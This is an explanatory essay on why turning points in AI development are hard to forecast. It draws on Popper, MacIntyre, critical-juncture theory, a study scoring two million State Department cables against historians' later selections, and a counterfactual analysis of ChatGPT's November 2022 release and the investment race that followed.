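# Turning points in AI development that cannot be forecast: how to find them, what can be tracked, and what past cases teach

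## What a turning point is, and why some cannot be forecast

A turning point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is a decision or event that lastingly changes the course AI would otherwise have taken. Common candidates include the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a government's veto of a safety law. Companies, governments and researchers who plan for AI want to anticipate such points, and sometimes they can, because votes are scheduled and data centres take years to build. Other turning points arrive without warning or look trivial when they happen. Historians, philosophers and political scientists studied this problem long before AI became a policy issue, and most of the concepts for handling it come from them.

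The trajectory of AI is how specific aspects of it change over years, such as the capability of the systems, the money going into them, who leads, and what rules apply. A turning point in one aspect may not be a turning point in another. Moving abroad at twenty, for example, may be a turning point in a person's career but make no difference to her health.

The definition includes "lastingly" because an event can fill the news for a month, after which every quantity returns to its earlier path. It includes "otherwise" because a large change can follow an event that did not cause it, if the change was coming anyway. Calling an event a turning point is therefore a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without it.

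An outdoor wedding illustrates four terms: forecast, indicator, scenario and counterfactual. A forecast gives a probability to a stated event by a stated date, such as a 30% chance of rain on Saturday afternoon. An indicator is something observable that shifts the probability, such as a falling barometer on Friday. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. The couple can work out where the guests will go if it rains, and who will move the chairs, without estimating how likely rain is. A counterfactual describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as the guests staying dry if the couple had hired a tent.

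### Four things that people may not know beforehand

An event is unforecastable when nobody has thought of it, or when nobody can estimate its probability in advance much more accurately than by guessing from past frequencies. This definition covers several kinds of ignorance that are worth distinguishing.

People may be uncertain about an event's date or its outcome. Seismologists can identify a fault that will rupture again but not the year it will happen. Before an election, people know the date but not the outcome. Claims about history often confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, but some keep them separate. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin claimed to know the direction of social change but conceded that Marxists did not know its speed and so could not date it.

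A deeper kind of ignorance is not knowing what kinds of events are possible. Nobody in 1800 thought a nuclear accident likely or unlikely, because nobody had the idea of one. Preparing for something no one has described is very different from preparing for an election with two possible winners.

Finally, people may watch an event happen and know its result but still miss its importance, a failing that one study of American diplomatic cables has measured. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in the 1950s, is a good example. It let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) cites other scholars' finding that a low-level German customs official suggested the clause and that the member states did not foresee its impact. National judges then found the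 Court a useful ally in domestic battles, litigants used it to change policy at home, and the flow of cases let the Court build up a body of law. Over the following decades, the treaties came to function as a constitution.

### Popper and MacIntyre on the limits of prediction

Better data and theories would remove some of this ignorance, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of it is permanent. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should find the laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the steps of his argument. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.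 He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, so no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for prediction, and historicism has the wrong aim.

The whole argument depends on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper's short case for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this is not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he argued at greater length that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

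Popper noted that his argument excludes prediction only as far as growing knowledge influences events. It allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. It also allows forecasts of rates and ranges. The editor of a chemistry journal doesn't know what next year's papers will report but has a fairly good idea of how many will arrive. An engineer who cannot say which battery design will win may still give a sensible range for the price of batteries in five years. Predictions from inside knowledge are possible too, since the longer proof concerns a predictor's own future results. For example, a company with a finished but secret AI model already knows about a development that will surprise everyone else next month.

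In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued more broadly that the things social scientists study lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation needs. Chapter 8 of his book *After Virtue* (1981) gives four separate reasons for this. According to the North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, his larger aim was to expose the bureaucratic roles that depend on a claim to predictive power.

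MacIntyre, borrowing from Popper, identifies radically new concepts as one source of unpredictability. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to say what a wheel is, and by doing so invents it. The argument does not apply to new combinations of familiar ideas. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because he already had the ideas of a bird and a machine and could combine them. Many inventions that people call unforeseeable are also combinations of familiar parts. In those cases, people could have predicted the kind of event, and only its date or importance was unpredictable.

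MacIntyre adds a mathematical argument that does not work. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that gets every formula right, and a forecaster only has to do better than chance on some of them.

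Another source of unpredictability is choices that people have not yet made. A woman torn between two jobs cannot predict which she will take. A friend who knows her well might be able to, unless her decision depends on choices the friend has not yet made, such as whether to give her advice. This problem grows with the observer's influence over the decision. It is serious for a minister's closest adviser but slight for a polling company, and pollsters do estimate how millions of undecided people will vote in total.

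Strategy makes forecasting harder. Rivals try to predict one another while staying unpredictable themselves, and each gains by spreading false information, which also misleads outsiders. Real conflicts also lack a fixed list of players and pieces. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, lost the real battle. The player knows which units will fight, over what ground and for how long, whereas Lee did not know there would be a battle at Gettysburg. Yet strategic thinking can also make people easier to predict. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating, most chose Grand Central Station at noon.

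The last source is accident. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and according to MacIntyre, a cold at Waterloo led Napoleon to hand over command to Marshal Ney, who then made bad decisions. No battle plan can allow for every such accident. But accidents happen with some regularity across many cases, which is how insurers stay in business, and an observer can often see that a situation is fragile without knowing what will upset it, as when an old king has no heir.

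MacIntyre accepted that much of social life is predictable. People keep schedules, colds are more common in winter, and class strongly affects schooling. But he expected even the best generalisations about society to hold only "characteristically and for the most part", with counter-examples that nobody can eliminate. He also insisted that an unpredictable event may be fully explainable afterwards, so a convincing explanation of an upheaval is not evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

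The four kinds of ignorance have different causes. New concepts mainly keep us from knowing what kind of event will happen. Undecided choices and strategy keep us from knowing the outcome and often the date, and accident keeps us from knowing the date most of all. All of these make an event's importance hard to forecast, because how much it matters depends on what people later do with it, as the judges and litigants did with Article 177.

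### Critical junctures and near misses

Political scientists study critical junctures, which Capoccia and Kelemen define as relatively short periods with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade can be a critical juncture for a result a century later but not for one the following year. The probability must be higher than it is before and after the period. A juncture is also critical only for a particular outcome, since a crisis that remakes a country's parties may leave its system of government unchanged.

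Choices matter less after a turning point because of path dependence, which means that early choices make it harder to change course later. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everybody has a reason to join it, and soon nobody will switch. Capoccia and Kelemen accept this mechanism but think the story leaves out power. In Europe, the side of the road often had little to do with drivers' habits. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent.

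Contingency is the degree to which the outcome of a juncture could easily have been different. It is not the same as randomness. In *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, Capoccia stresses that earlier conditions limit people's options but leave them real choices within those limits.

Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is Germany in January 1933, which they take from the historian Henry Turner's book on the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner thought a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military government was. The army could control public order, many in the army disliked Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. About a dozen men made the decisions, and Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to decide otherwise.

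To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen use two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of the eventual outcome, from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level at the end, and it counts for more when the final level is close to 1. Temporal leverage is the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself. Together they give a score for "criticalness":

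CJ = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome, and P₁ is its probability after the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The logarithm keeps events in the distant past from always ranking highest.

Using their figures, suppose a decision made years before an outcome raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and another made only hours before raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The probability part of the formula is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, a sevenfold difference before accounting for time. In the German case, a juncture of one month and a regime of twelve years make the time part ln 144, or about 5.

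Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula to clarify what rival historians disagree about, not to calculate scores. They define T₁ as the time until the outcome, but in their German example they count how long the outcome lasted, and the two could differ greatly in a fast-moving field. A bigger problem for anyone looking ahead is that P₁ and T₁ describe the period after the juncture, so before it they have to be forecast too.

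Some methodologists object to assigning probabilities to past events, arguing that an event that happened has a probability of 1. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, replies that people judge past likelihoods all the time. For example, officers reviewing a successful mission still want to know whether it had been likely to succeed or had just been lucky. This seems right, and the idea of a turning point would make little sense without such judgments.

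The two measures also help separate an important step from a turning point. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and takes precedence over national law. Europe's legal order needed both doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that the rulings were a critical juncture. The Court had a constant motive to expand its power and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later. The same doubt applies to any technical discovery that several laboratories are close to making.

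The definition depends on what choices could have changed, so a critical juncture can end with the old arrangements restored. In such a near miss, lasting change was possible but did not happen. Suppose a government's survival looks 90% likely, drops to 40% in a crisis and recovers to 95%. Comparing before and after shows a rise of five points. Capoccia and Kelemen's formula uses the lowest probability so that it captures the 55-point rise from the crisis. Leaving out near misses would also bias the evidence. Capoccia's study of Europe between the wars covers democracies that survived their crises as well as ones that collapsed, and comparing them lets him identify the decisions that mattered. Forecasters have the same reason to count near misses. If they estimate how often crises bring lasting change using only crises that did, the answer will always be 100%.

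Other scholars put less weight on choice. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, describe critical junctures as shocks that magnify small existing differences between countries. On this view, a forecaster should study those differences more than the individual decision-makers. Capoccia agrees that conditions set the range of options but denies that they settle the result, and he cites the historical sociologist Thomas Ertman on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in wartime, without producing reform. Reform required specific decisions by particular politicians around 1830. The example supports Capoccia's view on when reform happened, but it is weaker evidence that Britain could have avoided reform for good.

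Dunning cites an objection to path dependence from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. If a country has a 0.8 chance of staying on its path at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only about a one-half chance of still being on that path after three steps. At 0.7, the chance is about a third. The objection is weaker where each step makes the next one more likely, as on Arthur's island. So a claim that an event caused lasting change needs to include a mechanism that keeps the change in place.

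### Judging a claim about what would have happened

All of these judgments rest on counterfactuals, and it is easy to invent counterfactuals that suit one's theory. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for them in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through with comments and objections:

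1. Clarity: specify what changes and what result is supposed to follow, and alter one cause at a time.
2. Logical consistency: the principles that link the change to the result must fit with each other and with the change.
3. Historical consistency, or minimal rewrite: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: the linking principles must agree with well-established theory.
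5. Statistical consistency: they must agree with well-established statistical generalisations too.
6. Projectability: they must have testable implications elsewhere, and those must hold up.

Logical consistency is the least obvious of these. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to one of Fogel's supporting claims, that Americans without railroads would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. He argued that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years earlier should also predict railroads. Virmajoki finds the criterion too strict, because we can suppose a change without asking how it came about. For example, 1,000 bacteria that double every hour will number 4,000 after two hours, not 8,000, but we can still work out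 that if there were 8,000 then, there would be 16,000 an hour later.

January 1933 illustrates minimal rewrite and projectability. A counterfactual in which Hitler dies in the First World War rewrites more than a decade of German politics, and nobody can trace what else would have been different. A counterfactual in which President Hindenburg grants General Kurt von Schleicher, the chancellor, the emergency powers he requested that January changes only one decision, which Hindenburg really faced. If such a small change leads to a different regime, the outcome was contingent.

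Whether it does lead there depends on a linking principle, roughly that an army willing to rule can keep a mass fascist party out of power. Projectability means testing that principle on other countries. In Estonia in 1934, the head of government and a general declared a state of emergency and arrested the leaders of the far-right Vaps movement, which never took power. In Romania, King Carol II set up a dictatorship in 1938 and his gendarmes killed the leader of the fascist Iron Guard, but the Guard entered government in 1940. So the principle holds in Estonia and fails in Romania, unless one blames the Romanian result on the territory the country had just lost to its neighbours. Virmajoki's main objection to projectability is that when a test fails, the fault may lie in the generalisation or in some assumption made alongside it.

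He also denies that minimal rewrite is a universal rule. A far-fetched change can still identify a true cause. The rule keeps counterfactuals close to cases we have evidence for, and it is necessary when the aim is to show contingency, as with turning points.

Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could keep producing the counterfactuals it likes. Virmajoki is not much troubled by this, because people have to estimate the future now, using the same generalisations that counterfactuals rely on, and cannot wait for them to be fully tested. He would rather map the possible histories and futures that each theory allows, and use the maps to see where the theories need more work.

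## Can people recognise a turning point as it happens? The State Department cables

The governments that signed the Treaty of Rome did not foresee how important Article 177 would become. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that even complete knowledge of the present would not prevent such oversights. In 2019 researchers tested his idea on almost two million American diplomatic cables. The diplomats' own markings poorly predicted which cables historians would later select. A computer model did better but still missed most of them.

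### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it down immediately. In 1618 the chronicler would record that rebels in Prague had thrown royal officials out of a window, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. The chronicler would also record Isaac Newton's birth without knowing what he would go on to do.

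Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for descriptions such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) that these sentences refer to two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Historians depend on them because explaining why something mattered usually means connecting it with what followed. A chronicler recording events as they happen cannot write them, however complete the record, because the later event has not happened yet.

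In *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, Virmajoki (2025) objects that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with relations between them. A man becomes a father when his child is born, but his earlier self does not change, and the events of 1618 did not change in 1648 either. Predicting an event's significance therefore amounts to predicting later events.

If Danto's argument is right, people cannot know an event's significance at the time, but they can still make a good guess. Van den Akker's example is Danto's own book. Someone who called it an instant classic in 1965 might have pointed to its reception that year, which could support a forecast but could not establish that the book was a classic. By 1985 there was different evidence, including a new edition.

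According to *What did Danto show?*, the problem is not special to history and has little practical importance. When an animal population splits, biologists cannot tell whether a new species will result. Sometimes the obstacle is a missing concept, as when Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and did not notice the scored rocks and moraines left by glaciers. Scientists already know that open questions have to wait and that new concepts may overturn old explanations, so they lose little by admitting it. This view is reasonable for a historian, who can wait, but a company or government that has to respond this month needs to know how often early judgments turn out to be wrong.

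### Scoring two million cables

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tests this by comparing how important events seemed at the time with how important they were later judged to be. It uses 1,952,029 cables sent between the State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973, when the department began storing cables electronically, to 1979, the last year the government had declassified. Each cable stands for an event, and most concerned routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy parties.

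State Department historians judged which cables were important by selecting them for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history they compile decades after the events. By law, it must be a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" account of American foreign policy. The historians had selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

To measure how important a cable was judged to be at the time, two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 features that seemed to show how important the sender thought a message was. Each feature had a positive or negative weight, and a cable's score was the sum of the weights. Features that raised the score included "eyes only" instructions, a high secrecy level and the label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. Tags for administrative business lowered the score.

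Precision and recall measure how well a score flags the cables that historians selected. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians selected. Recall is the share of the historians' selected cables that were flagged. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 only if every selected cable is flagged and no others are.

When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others, the diplomats' markings had an F1 score of 0.86. The score fell to 0.33 with 50 other cables for each selected one, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 with the full collection. In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be in the official history than the lowest-scoring ones, a gap more than forty times the average rate of inclusion, 0.09%.

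The researchers then built a machine-learning model that combined many small decision rules, which they called a simulated ideal chronicler. It used all the markings and tags, as well as the text of each cable sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 to recognise the kinds historians had selected, then tested it on the 321,654 cables of 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

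| Method, tested on 1979 | Cables picked | Of these, selected by historians | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 16% |

Both methods beat chance easily. A random draw of 770 cables would contain a selected one less than half the time. The markings did about 40 times better than such a draw, and the model did about 260 times better than a random draw of as many cables as it picked. But more than six in seven of the model's picks were wrong, and it missed about five in six of the cables it was meant to find.

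### The two errors and why they grow

The first error is to treat an event as historic when it is not. The researchers read the 25 cables that ranked highest by their markings but that historians left out. Almost all were secret, and many carried the Cherokee label or the "flash" code for urgent messages. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Such cables mattered a great deal when they were sent. Matthew Connelly, the Columbia University historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" (*Automating History's First Draft*, 2019).

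The opposite error is to overlook an event that historians later care about. One cable that historians selected for the official volumes was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights, but the model gave it the second-lowest score of any selected cable. It was unclassified and administrative, and no other cable in the volumes for those years resembled it, so the model had no similar case to learn from.

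Combining the two methods would not have solved the problem. They agreed on only three of the selected cables, and together they found 41 of the 168.

Both errors grow with the number of documents. In 1979 the markings wrongly picked 753 of the 321,486 cables that historians did not select, an error rate of 0.23%. If there had been only 168 such cables, as many as historians selected, the same error rate would have produced less than one false alarm, against the same 17 correct picks. False alarms increase with the number of ordinary cables, while correct picks depend on the number of historic ones. Researchers can raise the cutoff to reduce false alarms, but then they miss more historic cables.

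Any imperfect search for something rare has this problem, including medical screening for an uncommon disease. The fall in the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.05 would have happened even if significance were fixed and visible at the time, as long as observers sometimes made mistakes. So the fall is not in itself evidence for Danto's view. Overlooked cases such as the hiring review support his view more directly, because their importance depended on later changes in society.

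### How far the result supports Danto

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". There are several reasons to think their figures make recognition look harder than it is.

The markings are an indirect measure of what the diplomats thought about a cable's historical importance, because "flash" means that somebody has to read the cable immediately. The diplomats might have done better than their markings suggest if someone had asked them which cables would interest historians in thirty years.

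The official history is also an imperfect measure of which cables mattered. When many cables cover one negotiation, its editors need only a few, and a method that picks any of the others is marked wrong. The researchers checked the model's 173 false alarms by hand and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had picked correctly. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the model's precision to 55% and its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24. The model was therefore much better at finding important subjects than at finding the particular cables that historians chose. Recall would stay at 16%, because the model would still have missed the same cables.

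Whether a record appears in the series depends on space and secrecy as well as importance. The Historical Advisory Committee (2016) describes the difficulty of choosing the limited number of records that fit in a volume and then getting them declassified. In 1989 the department published a volume on Iran that left out the CIA's role in the 1953 coup (Federation of American Scientists, *History of 1953 CIA Covert Action in Iran to be Published*). The department's historians later wrote that the volume had been too incomplete to publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

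A similar gap probably affected the test year, 1979. The State Department's *Status of the Series* (2017) and *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* (2020) both list the volume on the Iranian Revolution, which covers January 1977 to November 1979, as still under declassification review. The study would have counted a cable about the fall of the Shah selected for that volume as unimportant, unless it also appeared elsewhere. Consistent with this, historians had selected about 0.095% of the cables from 1973 to 1978 but only 0.052% of those from 1979, even though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also happened that year.

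People also recognise some events at once, as they did with the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. History Lab's *Machine Made History*, an earlier project at Columbia, ranked the events of 1973 to 1977 by surges in cable traffic. The researchers compared this ranking with one the historian Daniel Sargent had drawn up with hindsight. Sargent put the Yom Kippur War of October 1973 first, and traffic about the Middle East had surged as soon as the war started. He put the 1976 arrest of China's radical Gang of Four seventh because the struggle over China's future after Mao had such large consequences, but Americans had barely noticed the arrest at the time.

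The fall of Saigon in 1975 shows the difference between a historic event and a turning point. It ranked fourth by cable traffic, after the researchers removed two surges that reflected only office routine. Sargent ranked it 31st of 49 because he thought the war's outcome was already inevitable by then. The event belongs in any history of the period, but if he is right, most of what followed would have happened anyway. Even a perfect forecast of what historians will write about would therefore not be a list of turning points.

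Finally, the model was far from an ideal chronicler, because it used only the cables and reduced their text to topics. Current language models handle text much better, but they have learned how the 1970s turned out. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Some researchers instead train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model for leaks of later knowledge with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model trained only on text written by the end of 1972 would allow a fairer test on the cables. Until someone runs that test, nobody can say how much of the error came from the model's weakness and how much from events that were not yet determined.

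### From a shortlist to AI announcements

The study does suggest that a model could make a useful shortlist for archivists. When the researchers tuned theirs to miss as few historic cables as possible, it discarded 96% of all cables and kept 80% of those that historians had selected. Applied to the 1979 cables, those rates would leave about 12,900 documents, about 134 of them historic. But a minister reading a shortlisted cable on the morning it arrived would know only that it had about a 1% chance of being historic, compared with 0.05% for cables in general.

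Reviewers for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, could similarly identify weak papers but could not tell which of the good ones would matter. The conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations.

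Part of this is a statistical effect, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports comparable figures for ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. The correlation between scores and citation rates was 0.46 across all submissions in 2020 but only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters. Much of the overall correlation arose because acceptance itself brings readers to a paper. Something similar probably happens with AI announcements, since a product that journalists call historic gets more users and imitators.

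Important AI announcements are also rare, so even a very good commentator would be wrong about most of the ones they call historic. Suppose that companies, laboratories and governments make 1,000 notable AI announcements in a year, and that five of them will still seem important in twenty years. A commentator who calls four of those five historic, and wrongly calls 5% of the others historic, would pick out about 54 announcements, of which 50 would be mistakes. The commentator's verdict would raise the probability that an announcement matters from 0.5% to about 7%, which is a good reason to look at it more closely but not to rewrite a company's strategy or a country's laws.

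The commentator would do better to replace "historic" with a checkable claim, such as that a new model will halve the price of a certain service within a year, or that three other governments will copy a rule. They should also spend some time on unexciting documents, such as procurement rules, technical standards and changes to licence terms. The hiring review was a dull administrative cable, and a search limited to urgent messages would have missed it.

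## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT as a free website open to anyone. Most people at the company expected little from it. Two months later about 100 million people were using it, and many writers now date the AI boom from its release. OpenAI's staff had misjudged their chatbot much as American diplomats often misjudged which of their cables would interest historians.

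Whether the release was a turning point depends on what would have happened without it. The public would probably have discovered chatbots within a year or so anyway, and the leading companies were already building ever larger models. The release made more difference to which company got the users and the money than to either of these developments.

### How OpenAI came to release it

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text which words are likely to come next. By 2020 OpenAI had built one of the most powerful, GPT-3, but it was hard to make it produce exactly what a user wanted. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), one team proposed to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conversation seemed a good setting for this because people's replies would show when the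 model had done well. The team started work in early 2022.

The chatbot's testers were lukewarm, mainly because they did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the training data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot was close to a last-ditch attempt and that he had not known whether it would work. He told Forbes, in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that none of the staff had thought it really useful.

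Kahn and Forbes both attribute the decision to the leadership as a group, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. In Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls that the launch came ten days after the decision. He and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave more detail on the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). The company was still debating whether to go ahead the night before the launch. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. Another question was whether two more weeks of training would improve the model. But the holidays were coming, and the team wanted feedback from real users. OpenAI was also raising money, although it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

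So the launch date could easily have been different. OpenAI might have waited until 2023 if ChatGPT had given worse answers to Sutskever's questions, or if the company had preferred to train it for two more weeks.

OpenAI called the launch a "low-key research preview", and many employees did not notice it. Others bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. More than a million people tried it in five days. Turley first thought the company's usage dashboard had broken, but by the fourth day he believed the product would change the world. Altman still told staff at their Christmas party that interest would die down. In January he said he had expected about a tenth of the response.

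MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that some estimates put the number of users at 100 million by January 2023. In July 2026 The Information (2026) reported that ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly users, a number OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. The guesses before launch were too low by a factor of ten or more, while the later forecast was too high but missed by only seven months. It is much easier to forecast the growth of a product people already use than to forecast whether they will take to a new one.

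### What OpenAI's rivals had

At least three other companies had a comparable system or had just tried to release one. Google's chatbot, LaMDA, was fluent enough to convince one employee, Blake Lemoine, that it was sentient. Google fired him, according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, and did not offer LaMDA to the general public as a product. The company had a commercial reason for caution, since search brought in about 60% of its revenue and a chatbot that gives direct answers competes with search.

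Meta, the owner of Facebook, did release a language model to the public. It put Galactica online days before ChatGPT appeared and withdrew it after about 72 hours because it was generating fake scientific papers. Galactica is the nearest thing to a near miss in this case. The main result was embarrassment for a large company, so putting a language model online was evidently not enough to start a boom.

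According to a blog post by Dev Technosys, a software vendor, Anthropic had a model of similar ability, Claude, and chose to keep it private. The post attributes this account to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded. The evidence is thin because the account is secondhand and flatters Anthropic. If it is true, Claude is the best evidence that somebody else could have released a similar chatbot within months.

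Because of these rivals, two small changes to history are worth testing. In one, OpenAI holds back its chatbot until GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In the other, a rival releases a good public chatbot first. Both follow the rule of minimal rewrite, because people at the time had these options.

### Public attention

Public attention to researchers who study language and computers rose sharply. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that she counted only five workdays without media contact between January and June 2023. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was invited to testify before Congress. The public soon turned its attention to the dangers of AI as well. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, warning that AI could cause human extinction.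 *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, less than two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the experts' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI.

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, thinks this attention would have come anyway. In Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he attributes ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what people thought language models could do and what they could actually do. He says the gap would have closed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 was released. On this view, the first counterfactual delays the public's discovery of AI by about three and a half months.

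GPT-3 is a reason to doubt such a short delay. When it came out in 2020, Callison-Burch found that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken one of his doctoral students five years. Researchers were shocked, but most of the public noticed little, because OpenAI offered the model to developers, not ordinary users. When ChatGPT came out two and a half years later, the model behind it had already been available for months. The mismatch could therefore last a long time if nobody offered the public a free and simple chat page. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers, the wait might have been longer than Christiano supposes.

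Still, a delay of several years seems unlikely. OpenAI had already built the chat interface and wanted people to use it, and rivals had chatbots of their own. A delay would also have made the surprise bigger, since the public would have encountered a stronger model with no warning. Christiano makes a similar argument about slowing AI in general. He argues that if people underestimate AI for longer, change comes more slowly at first and more abruptly afterwards.

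If a rival had released a chatbot first, people would have paid attention to different things. ChatGPT introduced AI to hundreds of millions of people as a general assistant from a small company they had never heard of. Google might have introduced it as a feature of its search engine, and Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and worried more about safety, might have put more limits on it. Nobody can say how public opinion would have differed, but users form habits, and journalists and legislators tend to call the company whose product everyone is talking about.

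Cybernetic Forests offers another explanation for ChatGPT's success, that pandemic isolation left people wanting safe, undemanding conversation. This is plausible as a partial cause, but it makes little difference to the two counterfactuals here, because social conditions would have been nearly the same after a delay of a few months. Testing the idea would require imagining the chatbot's release years earlier, which is a much larger change to history.

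### The pace of investment

In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI of up to $10 billion. OpenAI had expected less than $30 million of revenue in 2022, but forecast $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Google reportedly declared a "code red", and in the spring its parent company, Alphabet, merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the whole investment boom followed from the decision to release a product that most people at OpenAI did not believe in.

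That sequence of events is probably right, but some of the money was coming anyway. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had already invested $3 billion. OpenAI was in the middle of a funding round when it launched ChatGPT. Sutskever already knew how well the still-secret GPT-4 performed, and an investor who had seen it did not need ChatGPT to be convinced.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to quantify the difference. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this was too high. He listed other causes that could be given just as much credit, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's decision not to scale up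 its models aggressively and the unexpected success of the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. He argued that if each counted for that much, their combined effect would be far larger than the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

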